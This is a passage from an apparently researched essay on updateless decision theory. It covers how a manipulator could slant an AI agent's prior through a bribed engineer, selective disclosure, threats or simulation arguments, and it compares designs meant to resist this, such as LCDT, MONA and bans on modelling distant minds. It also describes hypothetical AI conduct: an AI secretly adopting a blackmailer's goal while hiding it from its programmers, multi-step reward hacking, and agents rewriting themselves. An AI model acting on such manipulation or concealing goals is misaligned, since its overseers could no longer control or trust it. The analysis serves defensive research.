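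A saboteur could also block bargaining by adding a hypothesis whose values are the exact opposite of another's. No agreement can then benefit both, so the product of gains cannot rise above zero. Demski tentatively proposes requiring a good result only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes what humans value. The designer would then have to choose the coalition.

A commenter found a flaw in the formula. If a policy does worse than the fallback under two hypotheses, the product of the two losses is positive and can be large, so the agent might choose that policy. The designer has to exclude such policies explicitly.

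### Who chooses the restriction

Sterkenburg describes the mainstream Bayesian view that rationality requires a person's probabilities to be coherent but doesn't require any particular starting prior. If that is right, none of these restrictions can be neutral, and whoever chooses one has some power over the agent. But that power is sometimes harder to abuse than the power to write the prior directly.

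Requiring an AI to use its makers' own prior changes the least, because the engineer can still choose a convenient number and call it an estimate. A limit on links between worlds is harder for a sponsor to use in favour of one being, since it applies to every being in the prior. To influence a standard machine or an agreed loss function, the sponsor would need the consent of several developers, some of whom would lose by it. The worst-case rule makes it harder to manipulate the agent with offers but easier with threats. Bargaining with an updateful fallback removes most of the manipulator's power, but also most of the reason for building an updateless agent.

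It also matters whether an engineer can choose the machine after meeting the sponsor. Suppose a regulator approves 16 universal machines, and each has an independent 5% chance of putting the music lover's odds above 1 to 100. A bribed engineer who can choose among all 16 has a 56% chance of finding at least one that does. If the regulator instead assigns each developer a machine at random, the chance is 5%. The regulator could still rig the list, but it would have to know in advance which beings it wanted to favour.

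## Letting the agent revise its prior

Any restriction on a prior has to be right before the agent starts running, because an updateless agent never corrects what the restriction lets through. Another remedy is to let the agent replace its prior once it understands more. It could then undo a slant that a bribed engineer had written in. But other parties can influence what the agent comes to understand, so even people who never had access to the original prior can manipulate its replacement.

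### Thinking of something new

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider agents whose priors leave out some hypotheses. An agent with limited time to think may fail to conceive of a hypothesis, like someone playing a board game without knowing one of its rules. If the agent later conceives of a possibility its prior left out, it undergoes *awareness growth*. Macé et al. worry that in a commitment race, an early AI system might commit without having conceived of, for example, a counterpart's unfamiliar idea of fairness.

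If an agent's prior covers only X and Y, the agent is certain that one of them is true. When it thinks of a third possibility, Z, ordinary updating keeps Z's probability at zero whatever the evidence, so the agent needs to assign new probabilities to all three.

A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. This isn't always possible, since a newly discovered rule may forbid the move it had planned. An *open-minded* updateless agent revises its prior in three steps:

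1. It lists the possibilities it can now conceive of.
2. It gives them the probabilities that, by its present understanding, it should have given them at the start.
3. It switches to the policy that is best by those probabilities, choosing among policies that match what it has already done.

The new probabilities leave out what the agent has observed. In the counterfactual mugging, an open-minded agent that sees tails has not thought of anything new, so its prior still gives heads a probability of one half, and it pays.

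### A game of Chicken

In the main example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor. The predictor moves first, knowing how Alice will respond to each move. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if both dare.

A normal predictor makes the best reply to Alice's policy. It swerves if she would dare even when dared, and dares if she would swerve. A crazy predictor dares whatever her policy is. It needn't be irrational, since it may have committed to daring for reasons Alice hasn't considered. Let p be Alice's prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

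| Alice's reply to a dare | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected value | At p = 0.05 | At p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | It swerves: 0 | Both dare: −10 | −10p | −0.5 | −5 |
| Swerve | It dares: −1 | It dares: −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is better when p exceeds 1/10. This is the threshold c/h from the extortion example, with c = 1 and h = 10.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare no matter what happens, and is certain that the predictor will therefore swerve. It dares instead. Macé and colleagues assume that this makes her think of crazy predictors, although she might also suspect that she had misperceived what happened.

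Alice then has to decide what p should have been. If she gives equal probability to every type of predictor she can think of, p is 0.5 and she swerves. She might instead consider how predictors come to exist and what strategies evolution would have given them. If this leads her to a p of 0.05, she dares.

The second case shows how revision differs from updating. An updateful Alice would swerve at any value of p, because the predictor has already dared and swerving now loses 1 instead of 10. An open-minded Alice with p at 0.05 infers that this predictor must be crazy, since a normal one would have foreseen her policy and swerved. She dares anyway and loses 10, because daring was the policy with the higher expected value under her revised prior.

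A normal predictor can exploit the first case. If it foresees that daring Alice will lead her to set p at 0.5, it dares her just to make her think of crazy predictors. She then swerves and loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. The trick fails if she would set p at 0.05, because the predictor would foresee a crash.

### Optimal in advance or safe from exploitation

The example leads to two versions of open-minded updatelessness. In the *ex-ante optimal* version, the agent always follows the policy that is best under its revised prior. In the *unexploitable* version, it follows that policy unless doing so would let an adversary profit from having caused the revision, in which case it keeps to the policies it would have accepted before the revision.

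When p is 0.5, the unexploitable Alice dares. A normal predictor therefore swerves, but she crashes into a crazy one. Under her revised prior, she expects to lose 5, while the ex-ante optimal Alice expects to lose 1. When p exceeds 1/10, no policy in this game is both unexploitable and optimal under the revised prior.

Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version and think that the other version "unduly privileges avoiding exploitation." In later discussion, they pointed out that if Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start and given them a probability of 0.5, she would have chosen to swerve then too. Normal predictors would have exploited that, so the revision leaves her no worse off than full awareness would have. On this view, others have a reason to make her aware only of things she would have wanted to know.

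Daniel Kokotajlo, who had described commitment races, replied that the race would start again. Agents could commit to strange strategies so that others would revise their priors to include those strategies and then find it best to comply. He argued that someone who gives in to threats would also have wanted to give in had they known what was coming, yet we still call them exploitable. But he thought it plausible that a reconstructed prior is harder to influence than ordinary beliefs, because an act the agent had already considered doesn't change its prior.

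The defence depends on how well Alice chooses p. Suppose only 1 predictor in 100 is crazy, but she sets p at 0.5 because she has just thought of the two types and knows nothing else about them. She therefore swerves, though by the true proportions swerving loses 1 and daring loses only 0.1 on average. The normal predictors benefit from her crude rule for new possibilities, which she would not have wanted in advance. A manipulator will look for possibilities to which the agent's rule gives too much probability.

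Alice could start out more cautious by reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of." *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models such an agent. It knows that it is unaware of some possibilities and assigns a value to learning something unforeseeable, but it still can't predict which observation would make it abandon its current view. Reserving this probability might stop Alice from committing too early, but she still has to choose p once she has thought of crazy predictors.

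An open-minded agent may also want to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think it would need at least one of three reasons: revision takes too much computation, revision could lead to beliefs or preferences the agent doesn't now endorse, or others respond differently to closed-minded agents. Others may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, for instance, which would make it a more effective commitment. An agent that expects manipulation has the second reason, but if somebody has already biased its prior, becoming closed-minded would make that bias permanent.

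### Updating after a delay

Awareness growth adds possibilities that the prior left out, so it doesn't help if the prior already contains Lizard World but gives it too much weight. Demski's essay on updatelessness considers a condition that would help, *Eventual Learning*, which lets evidence into the prior after a delay.

At time t, the agent follows the policy that is best according to the beliefs it would have after updating on everything it observed up to an earlier time, f(t). The function f never decreases and grows without limit, so the agent eventually updates on every observation. If f(t) = t, there is no delay and the agent is updateful.

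For example, let f(t) be t/10 rounded down, with t in weeks. In the endless mugging, the agent learns in week 1 that the coin landed tails, but its prior doesn't include this until week 10. It pays Omega nine times, or $900, and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent keeps paying, because each result is still too recent to be in its prior. Demski wants both behaviours, so that an agent accepts counterfactual muggings in general but doesn't keep paying forever for the sake of one imaginary world.

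The delay also limits what a manipulator can gain by planting a being in another world. Once the evidence that this being doesn't exist enters the prior, the agent stops serving it, so the manipulator would have to demand something the agent can finish within nine weeks.

An extortionist in the actual world can exploit the delay by waiting. Suppose it threatens the agent in week 1 and can keep the threat open until week 10. By then the agent's prior includes the fact that somebody has threatened it, so the agent no longer sees refusing as a way to prevent the threat. If the extortionist has really committed itself to punishing refusal, the agent gives in. A strategic extortionist who foresees this will make the threat.

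The agent also has a reason to remove the delay rule before it takes effect. In week 1, it still values each future payment to Omega at $4,950, so it wants to commit to paying forever. Demski's imaginary critic makes this point against any departure from updatelessness. Demski answers that updateless agents may rewrite themselves too. He uses Eventual Learning to show that the updateless rule can conflict with learning. He doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning, and he leaves open which broad priors would avoid the conflict.

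### When the makers don't know their own prior

Demski argues for some kind of updating with a case in which the makers of a superintelligent AI have narrowed their own prior down to two candidates, P1 and P2. They can't tell which is correct, but the AI could. Suppose P1 is correct, and an updateless AI that gave each candidate a probability of one half would cause an outcome that is catastrophic according to P1. The makers would then want the AI to find out which candidate is correct and discard the other.

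The forum user cousin_it objected that an ordinary updateless agent can already do this. For example, the agent might face two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other leading to a loss of $10,000, and a long computation that shows which is which. An updateless agent plans to do the computation and open the envelope with the $100, or to open neither if it runs out of time. Its policy depends on what it finds, so it benefits from learning without changing its prior.

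Demski replied with an example that he later developed in *Geometric UDT*. In it, humans value either puppies or rainbows, each with probability one half, and an AI can find out which within three seconds of starting. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows. Filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make.

| Policy | Expected value if only the actual world counts | Expected value if both worlds count |
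|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever humans value in each world | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite in each world | 0 | 95 |

If only the actual world counts, the best policy is to find out what humans value and make that. The last column assumes instead that if humans value rainbows, they value them equally in the world where humans turned out to value puppies, and vice versa. If the rainbow hypothesis is true, always making rainbows is then worth 100 in each world, or 200 in total. The hypothesis has a 50% chance of being false, so the expected value is 100, which is more than the 95 from making what humans value in each world. The AI therefore makes rainbows in both worlds, even after finding out that humans love puppies.

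Diffractor calls hypotheses of this kind "nosy neighbors." Values that apply to simulations or mathematical objects can extend to worlds that aren't actual, because one world can contain a detailed simulation of another, and mathematics arguably contains a description of both. Demski doesn't want to give these hypotheses zero probability, because human values may be like this.

A manipulator could make learning fail by planting such a hypothesis, even with a low weight. Suppose the rainbow hypothesis has a probability of 1%, and under it rainbows in the puppy world are worth K. Compared with matching each world, always making rainbows gains 0.01 × K in expected value and loses 0.99 × 90, so it is better if K exceeds 8,910. The same comparison, b × g against a × c, determines whether an updateless agent serves a merely possible being.

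Beliefs about links between worlds can have the same effect. Suppose the energy agent's client has either prior P1, which gives the music lover's world odds of 1 to 200, or prior P2, which gives it odds of 1 to 50. Making music is then worth −49.8 under P1 and +98.0 under P2. If the music lover responds separately to what the agent does after each finding, the agent makes music only if it finds that P2 is correct. But if the music lover rewards only an agent that would make music whatever it finds, always making music is worth 24.1, the average of the two values. The agent then makes music even after proving that the client's odds were 1 to 200.

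A commenter on *Geometric UDT* thought that always making rainbows was the right answer in the puppy example. The commenter argued that if people don't mind which world the good things are in, there is no point in finding out which world is actual, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski accepted this if "half rainbows, half puppies" fully describes what people want, but argued that if it describes their uncertainty about what they really want, always making rainbows risks a catastrophe that the AI could easily avoid. The commenter answered that people with such uncertainty who give both worlds equal weight should still choose rainbows.

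Both are right by their own standards. The commenter judges the policy by its expected value, while Demski wants a guarantee that holds whichever hypothesis is true. His remedy is bargaining between hypotheses, with an updateful policy as the fallback, and it gives that guarantee here. Every universe given to rainbows is one fewer for puppies, so neither hypothesis can improve on the fallback without the other losing, and each keeps one universe's worth of what it values. Another commenter suggested a simpler repair, building the AI to want its output to match the values it observes locally instead of maximising one pattern across all worlds.

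### Whether any rule can say when to learn

In his 2024 post on the limits of updatelessness, Martín Soto doubts that theorists can find a general solution to the trade-off between bargaining power and responding to what one learns.

Soto argues that an agent can't solve the problem by learning everything and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can exploit that dependence too, and if it doesn't, the agent has made the decision from its prior. Which information is safe to use therefore depends on the prior, and no rule gives the right answer for every prior.

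Alice's game illustrates this. She can be open-minded and swerve if a dare makes her think of crazy predictors, or she can dare regardless. If she is certain that the predictor is normal, being open-minded loses her 1 compared with daring regardless. If p is 0.5, it saves her 4. She can't tell whether to be open-minded without first settling p, which the revision was supposed to do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky also objected that updatelessness doesn't involve fearing information. An updateless agent learns by reacting to news the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn anything, but his concern was whether its actions should depend on what it learns. Agents with different priors will answer that question differently and may fail to coordinate.

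He also doubted that greater intelligence would solve the problem. As a machine gets better at Go, it can beat humans more easily, but not copies of itself. Similarly, smarter agents will find better ways to cooperate and to trick each other.

Yudkowsky's answer works for an agent whose prior is trustworthy. If a manipulator wrote the prior, the manipulator also determined what the past self would have wanted, so following those wishes carefully does not help.

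One proposed compromise is to update on the results of computations but not on observations. This would let an agent think freely without losing the benefits of updatelessness in cases like the counterfactual mugging. Soto questioned whether computations and observations can be cleanly separated, and whether other agents would forgo the advantages of committing before they think. Open-minded updatelessness requires reconstructing a prior that contains all of an agent's insights and none of its evidence, and Kokotajlo had similar doubts about whether this can be done.

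*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility under broad conditions. It also finds that when one party does this, both can gain in Nash bargaining. This is a good reason not to treat reflection as dangerous in general. But in Alice's game, a normal predictor dares because Alice is ready to reconsider, so a general result in favour of reflection doesn't settle whether she should reconsider there.

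### Which slants revision removes

Letting an agent revise its prior works best when the prior leaves possibilities out. Suppose a developer omits unconditional threateners from an agent's prior to make it a hard bargainer. If the agent is open-minded and meets one, it will think of the possibility and may start giving in. Giving in protects it from punishments its developer had ignored but loses the bargaining advantage, so a developer who wanted that advantage would build a closed-minded agent.

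However, the agent can add a missing possibility to its prior only if something makes it aware of that possibility. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) describes games in which players remain unaware of an action because nobody gains by mentioning it. If the prior omits a trading partner in another world, that partner cannot tell the agent that it exists.

Slanted odds are harder to remove than omissions. *Reverse Bayesianism*, a popular rule for awareness growth, keeps the ratios between the old possibilities' probabilities constant. Suppose the bribed engineer set the music lover's odds at 1 to 50, and the agent then thinks of another world and gives it a probability of 10%. The probabilities of the two original worlds fall from about 2% and 98% to about 1.8% and 88.2%, but the odds between them are still 1 to 50 and the agent still makes music.

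Macé and colleagues cite philosophers who reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule, because a new possibility may change the relative probabilities of the old ones. An agent that had never conceived of a bribed engineer might read the confession and decide it should have started with different odds. To choose those odds, it would need principles that the engineer hadn't also corrupted. Macé and colleagues hope to let agents adopt better principles for choosing priors as they discover them, but are not sure that good principles exist for questions of logic.

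Letting an agent revise its prior exposes it to manipulation by selective disclosure. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) formally models one agent deciding strategically whether to make another aware of something. The result depends on a *transition rule*, which specifies how the second agent's beliefs change when it becomes aware. A manipulator who knows an open-minded agent's transition rule can work out which ideas to mention.

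A manipulator can change an agent's choice using only true information. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) studies a player, A, who can't predict the other player, B, and so judges each move by the payoff it guarantees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving left gives A either 1 or 6, depending on B, and moving right gives either 3 or 4. A moves right, which guarantees 3. If B truthfully rules out the reply that leaves A with 1, moving left guarantees 6, so A switches. B will disclose this if it prefers the outcome on the left.

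Disclosure can also steer an agent by adding possibilities it had not considered. Suppose that, in the earlier pair of opposing worlds, one rewards making music with 10,000 and the other penalises it by 10,000. An open-minded agent has thought of neither world, but will give each the earlier odds of 1 to 50 once it does, so that the two cancel. If the sponsor mentions only the rewarding world, the agent expects to gain 200 and lose 100 by making music, so it makes music. It would stop if someone mentioned the penalising world, or if it habitually looked for the opposite of every being it hears about.

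The sponsor may be able to manipulate an open-minded agent through conversation alone, whereas a fixed prior required bribing an engineer or getting into the training process. Bribing an engineer could still work, because whoever writes the prior can usually also write the rule for revising it, and could choose a rule that preserves the slanted odds.

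## Building systems without updateless reasoning

The restrictions and revision rules discussed so far keep the updateless agent and try to control its prior. A developer could instead build an agent that doesn't use updateless reasoning. Planting a being in a prior works only if the being keeps its weight despite the evidence, the agent works out what the being wants, and the agent treats its own choice as affecting what the being does. Four proposals each remove at least one of these conditions. They were mostly designed to address other dangers, so the assessments below of how well they stop a manipulator are inferences.

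### Updating on everything

The simplest proposal is to build an updateful agent. Once such an agent sees that it is in the client's world, it works for the client, whatever prior odds the bribed engineer gave it.

How well this protects the agent depends on its decision theory. An agent that follows evidential decision theory may still trade with a partner in an unreachable part of the actual universe. If the engineer puts the music lover there, the agent can never observe evidence against the music lover's existence, so the odds stay at 1 to 50. An agent that follows causal decision theory ignores the music lover in either place, because its actions have no causal effect there.

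### Leaving distant minds out

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an article in an AI alignment wiki that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of, proposes designing the first advanced AI so that it "does not think about aliens, period." The agent's prior could then still give the music lover the same weight, but the agent would never work out what the music lover was offering.

One of the article's reasons is that an AI could be blackmailed. It might model a distant superintelligence that wants only paperclips, and conclude that the superintelligence will do something terrible unless the AI immediately adopts the same goal and hides this from its programmers. A hostile mind modelled in enough detail might also take over the system modelling it. If the AI modelled a whole alien civilisation, the beings in the model might be sapient, and the AI could wrong them.

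The proposal covers any AI more limited than what Yudkowsky calls a Sovereign, an AI that acts autonomously on a large scale. He knows of no task that requires such a limited AI to think about distant superintelligences. But the designers would have to suppress a line of thought that the AI has practical reasons to pursue. They would also have to keep it away from a factual question that would naturally come up, for instance when it tries to explain why we see no sign of alien civilisations (the Fermi paradox).

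A commenter on the article was not worried about simulated hostile minds, arguing that an AI with enough computing power to run one would probably also be thinking about how to think. The commenter's concern was whether the AI would judge its own robustness correctly, which developers have to solve anyway. Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind an AI whose preferences limit it to using a fraction of its abilities. A hostile mind inside it could be smaller and still be dangerous because it would not have those limits.

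A manipulator might also get around the ban by planting a being that doesn't look like a distant superintelligence. The music lover could be an ordinary company in a world where one election went differently. To exclude it, the designers would have to stop the agent from thinking about what people would have done in other circumstances, which many everyday tasks require.

### Treating other agents as unaffected

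*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) proposes "lonely causal decision theory", in which an agent assumes its choice has no effect on any other agent's decisions. The agent starts with a causal diagram that includes decisions. It follows every path from its own decision to another agent's, or to one of its own later decisions, and cuts the last link. It then picks the action with the best consequences in the altered diagram. The aim was to prevent deception, since an agent that sees no way to influence people has no reason to deceive them.

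Ordinary causal decision theory already ignores beings in other worlds. LCDT also removes the influence of extortionists in the actual world. Suppose an extortionist demands 10 and threatens a punishment of 1,000. In LCDT's altered causal diagram, the punishment is equally likely whether or not the agent pays, so the agent sees paying only as a loss of 10 and refuses. A strategic extortionist who predicts this makes no threat, but one who makes threats regardless will still punish the agent.

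The same cut makes the agent nearly useless for dealing with people. It can't ask a human to open a door, because it doesn't expect the request to change what the human does. It wouldn't pay a barista for a latte, though it might use a vending machine. One commenter pointed out that if a human supplies the agent's rewards, the agent becomes indifferent between all its actions. The proposal expresses the hope that such agents would still be useful for imitating people, which only requires predicting them.

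LCDT also needs a world model that labels the agents in it. If the model represents a human as mechanical parts, none of which counts as an agent, LCDT has no link to cut and deception becomes worthwhile again. An extortionist could exploit the same gap by delegating its punishment to an automatic device.

When the agent cuts the link to its own later decisions, it replaces the link with a fixed prior over what it will decide, which a manipulator could also set. This prior had no effect in the paper's test problems, but the paper describes a case where it would, in which the agent starts building a factory because it expects its later self to continue. Suppose starting a concert hall costs 10 and the hall will be worth 100 if the agent later finishes it. The agent starts building if its prior probability of finishing is above 0.1, so a manipulator can change its choice by raising that probability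 from 0.05 to 0.2.

Later work on short-sighted agents continued to rely on human approval. In a 2025 interview on AXRP, David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed MONA, a method that trains a system to choose each action by whether a human judges it to be generally good, rather than by the rewards that follow later. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes several steps to earn reward in a way its designers did not intend. MONA changes what training rewards but does not fix a decision theory, so it would not by itself settle how the system treats a being that predicts it.

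### Updating on computations but not observations

The compromise proposed under Soto's 2024 post is to update on computations but not on observations. This blocks only beings in worlds that a calculation can rule out. Suppose a manipulator plants an extortionist in a world where the trillionth digit of pi is odd. If the agent calculates that the digit is even, the extortionist's weight falls to zero. The music lover keeps its weight, because the agent learns by observation that it is in the client's world, and it doesn't update on observations. The lizards in Demski's example keep their weight for the same reason.

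The commenter who proposed the compromise accepted that the agent would lose some value in muggings that use a mathematical fact instead of a coin, but expected these to be rare. In those cases, the agent could commit itself by other means, such as building another agent. Soto replied that the agent would have to choose the commitment before it had thought much about anything, so it might choose a bad one.

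### What developers have said

Few public statements address whether deployed systems should reason acausally. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, distinguishes guiding a model with clear rules and decision procedures from cultivating good judgment. A model that relies on judgment has no written decision theory to check, so an auditor can find out how it reasons about predictors only by testing it.

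Asking a model which decision theory it favors is not a reliable test, because its answer can depend on context. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed decision theory and acausal trade in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, the first part of his commentary on Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Claude had told him that functional decision theory was correct. This theory is closely related to the updateless approach and treats a choice as the output of a procedure that predictors may also be running. Readers then pointed out that in other contexts Claude says it isn't obvious which theory is right. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz agreed that his question had not been neutral, because Claude had access to his identity and stored memories, which had probably influenced its answer.

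Some writers would not want AIs to avoid acausal reasoning altogether. *Acausal normalcy* argues that people who focus on the worst possible acausal trades, rather than on which trades are healthy or normal, are badly placed to make good ones. On that view, an agent that refuses to consider acausal trades gives up ordinary cooperation to avoid unusual threats.

### Selling boxes to a causal agent

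Causal decision theory blocks more of the manipulation than evidential decision theory does, but it has a different weakness. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 into each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and both know her predictions are right 75% of the time.

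Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains money only if the seller predicted wrongly. The seller's average gain on each sale is therefore

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25.

A causal agent buys a box anyway. It treats the boxes' contents as already fixed and estimates the probability that each contains money. The seller predicted that the agent would take the left box, the right box or neither, so at least one box must be full. The two probabilities therefore add up to at least one, so at least one of them is one half or more. That box seems to the agent to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 after subtracting its price. Once the agent has paid, it treats its own choice as evidence about the contents and regrets the purchase.

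The seller can also make the loss certain. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer pays because it knows it will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it. It could have kept all its money by refusing on both days.

The seller doesn't need to predict the agent well, which matters because a defender of causal decision theory could object that nobody can predict such an agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that any accuracy above 50% is enough if she adjusts the prize. At 51%, for example, she could put $2.02 in the boxes and gain about one cent per sale. They also point out that anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

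An agent that chooses by tossing a coin profits in the original game, because it picks a full box at least half the time. But if the seller can see the coin toss, she can empty both boxes whenever it happens. Tossing the coin then causes a loss, so the causal agent goes back to choosing without it.

An updateful agent that follows evidential decision theory buys neither box, so the loss comes from ignoring what a choice reveals about the seller's prediction, not from updating. A designer who prefers causal decision theory because it ignores distant beings leaves the agent open to the same loss from any nearby seller who can predict its choices.

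### Why an updateful agent may not stay one

An updateful agent that learns of the counterfactual mugging before Omega tosses the coin or predicts anything would commit to paying, either by signing a contract or by rewriting its own code. The same reasoning applies to every future case of this kind, including ones the agent cannot foresee, so it is simpler for the agent to become updateless in general or to build a successor that is.

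The agent makes that decision with the probabilities it has at the time. Worlds it has already ruled out do not regain their weight, so the timing determines how much of the prior's slant remains. Suppose the engineer wrote odds of 1 to 50 for the music lover's world, and each day's observations are ten times as probable in the client's world. An evidential agent that becomes updateless at once keeps the odds at 1 to 50 and makes music. If it waits a day, the odds fall to 1 to 500, below the threshold of 1 to 100, and it works for the client. A causal agent would not rewrite itself for the music lover's sake on either day, because the rewrite has no causal effect on the other world.

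The rewritten agent also may not be updateless. Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that an agent following evidential decision theory would choose something else. In his example, Alice and Bob each build a successor, and each successor can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can build one that never pays or one that is updateless. She thinks Bob is equally likely to build either kind, that two updateless successors would almost certainly act alike, and that her choice tells her nothing about Bob's.

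An updateless successor would pay, because it calculates that paying is worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 and refusing is worth nothing. But Alice expects Bob's successor to send $10 with probability one half whatever she builds, so she builds a successor that never pays, which gives her an expected $5.

Finnveden concludes that the agent wants its successor to benefit whoever the agent itself was correlated with when it made the choice. The successor would keep gathering evidence about who those agents were and change whom it benefits accordingly. If he is right, a false belief about such a correlation would be easier to correct in this successor than in an updateless agent. His argument assumes that nobody predicts or observes anyone else's choice. If Alice and Bob could each see what the other had built, he thinks the updateless successors would do much better.

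A commenter on Demski's essay about updatelessness argued that updateless agents have the same problem. An agent's later decision may be correlated with different things than its earlier decision about how to build itself, so the earlier agent may not want the later one to act on those later correlations. For example, a human who programs an AI probably decides much as other humans do, while a superintelligence that makes the corresponding decision a thousand years later probably decides much as other superintelligences do.

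Demski answered that any proof of stability will need assumptions. Here he would expect to assume that the environment responds only to an agent's policy, not to how the agent computes it. He did not think the argument seriously damaged the updateless approach, but found it quite plausible that the theory would need generalising. A developer who starts with an updateful agent therefore can't be sure that it will stay updateful, or predict what it would become.

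### The simulation that remains

An engineer can use the prior to steer even an agent that updates on what it observes and counts only causal effects, if the agent comes to think it might be in a simulation. Suppose the engineer gives odds of 1 to 50 to a world where the music lover is simulating the agent and will reward it for making music by producing 10,000 units of what the client wants. The agent would see the same things inside the simulation as outside it, so updating leaves the odds at 1 to 50. Making music gains 10,000 units in the simulation and loses 100 units outside it, so the threshold is again odds of 1 to 100, and the agent makes music. Unlike the updateless agent, it expects its choice to cause the reward.

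The agent gets useful evidence again when the promised reward is due. If it has made music and receives nothing, it learns that it is probably not in that simulation. The manipulator can therefore use the promise only once and will ask for something irreversible. A threat lasts longer because, if the music lover punishes only refusal, an agent that obeys never finds out whether the threat was real. AIXI similarly never tests the punishment in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior.

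According to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Rolf Nelson posted the earliest known version of this idea in a 2007 message. He wanted to use it against a hostile AI, which might spare humanity if it suspected that a friendly AI was simulating it.

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, last edited in 2016, considers the danger that a distant superintelligence uses the trick against an AI built by humans. The superintelligence could run so many copies of the AI that a simulation becomes the most likely explanation of what the AI sees. If the AI considers itself equally likely to be any of its copies, a thousand simulated copies raise the odds that it is in a simulation from 1:200 to 5:1.

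According to the article, the attack should work by default if the AI reasons about what causes its observations, believes that distant superintelligences care about what happens here and reason acausally, and has goals that depend on its beliefs about its surroundings. For example, an AI designed to do what its programmers really want must first identify its programmers. If it becomes convinced that the simulators are typing its input, it may start serving them.

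Paul Christiano, whom the article credits with noticing the problem, replied that if humans can imagine such scenarios, it seems futile to try to stop a sophisticated AI from considering them. He was more optimistic about straightforward ways of preventing the harm. Another reply treated an AI's extreme confidence that it is in a simulation as a failure to learn, since an AI that has wrongly predicted this a hundred times should stop predicting it. Yudkowsky objected that the belief might be correct, because a superintelligence would need very few resources to simulate an early AI and might run a million copies. In that case, a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would not prevent the problem.

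The table compares the designs by where the manipulator places the planted being.

| Design | In a world that observation rules out | In an unreachable part of the actual universe | Running a simulation of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful, evidential | Fails | Can work | Can work |
| Updateful, causal | Fails | Fails | Can work |
| No thought of distant minds | Fails if the ban covers the being | Fails if the ban covers the being | Fails if the ban covers the being |
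| LCDT | Fails | Fails | Works only if the reward or punishment is automatic, or the agent doesn't label the simulator as an agent |
| Updates on computations only | Can work | Can work | Can work |

### A limited tool and an autonomous agent

These costs are small for a tool that does one kind of work under supervision, such as checking code or forecasting electricity demand. It doesn't negotiate, so a rival gains nothing by committing first. Its operators can forbid it to buy boxes from people who predict its choices, and can stop it from rewriting itself. A weak enough system needs no ban on modelling distant minds because, as Arbital notes, the danger arises only if the system can model a dangerous mind or consider such decision theories.

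A more capable tool could work without goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published by the research organisation LawZero, proposes a system that makes predictions and has no preference about the outcomes they cause. Its designers would put any agency the system needs into separate parts that people can inspect. A merely possible being would have nothing to offer the predictor or threaten it with. The predictor could still give wrong answers if it believed it was in a simulation, and a biased prior would distort its forecasts where evidence was scarce.

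An autonomous agent that manages resources for years would face most of the drawbacks of leaving out updateless reasoning. Other agents would try to predict it, and some could have copies of its code. If it is updateful, it will give in to anyone who has really committed to punishing refusal, and strategic threateners will know this. If it is an LCDT agent, it can't make the agreements that its work requires. A ban on thinking about distant minds would also be harder to maintain, because the agent could rewrite itself and would have a reason to, and because its job would include explaining its surroundings correctly.

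The designers of such an agent may therefore only be able to delay updateless reasoning. They could prevent the agent from rewriting itself until it had observed the world for some time and they had checked its beliefs. The delay is still useful, because evidence can remove much of a slant in the prior before the agent fixes its probabilities. But a manipulator who knew when the delay would end could try to influence the agent's beliefs just before then, without access to the original prior.
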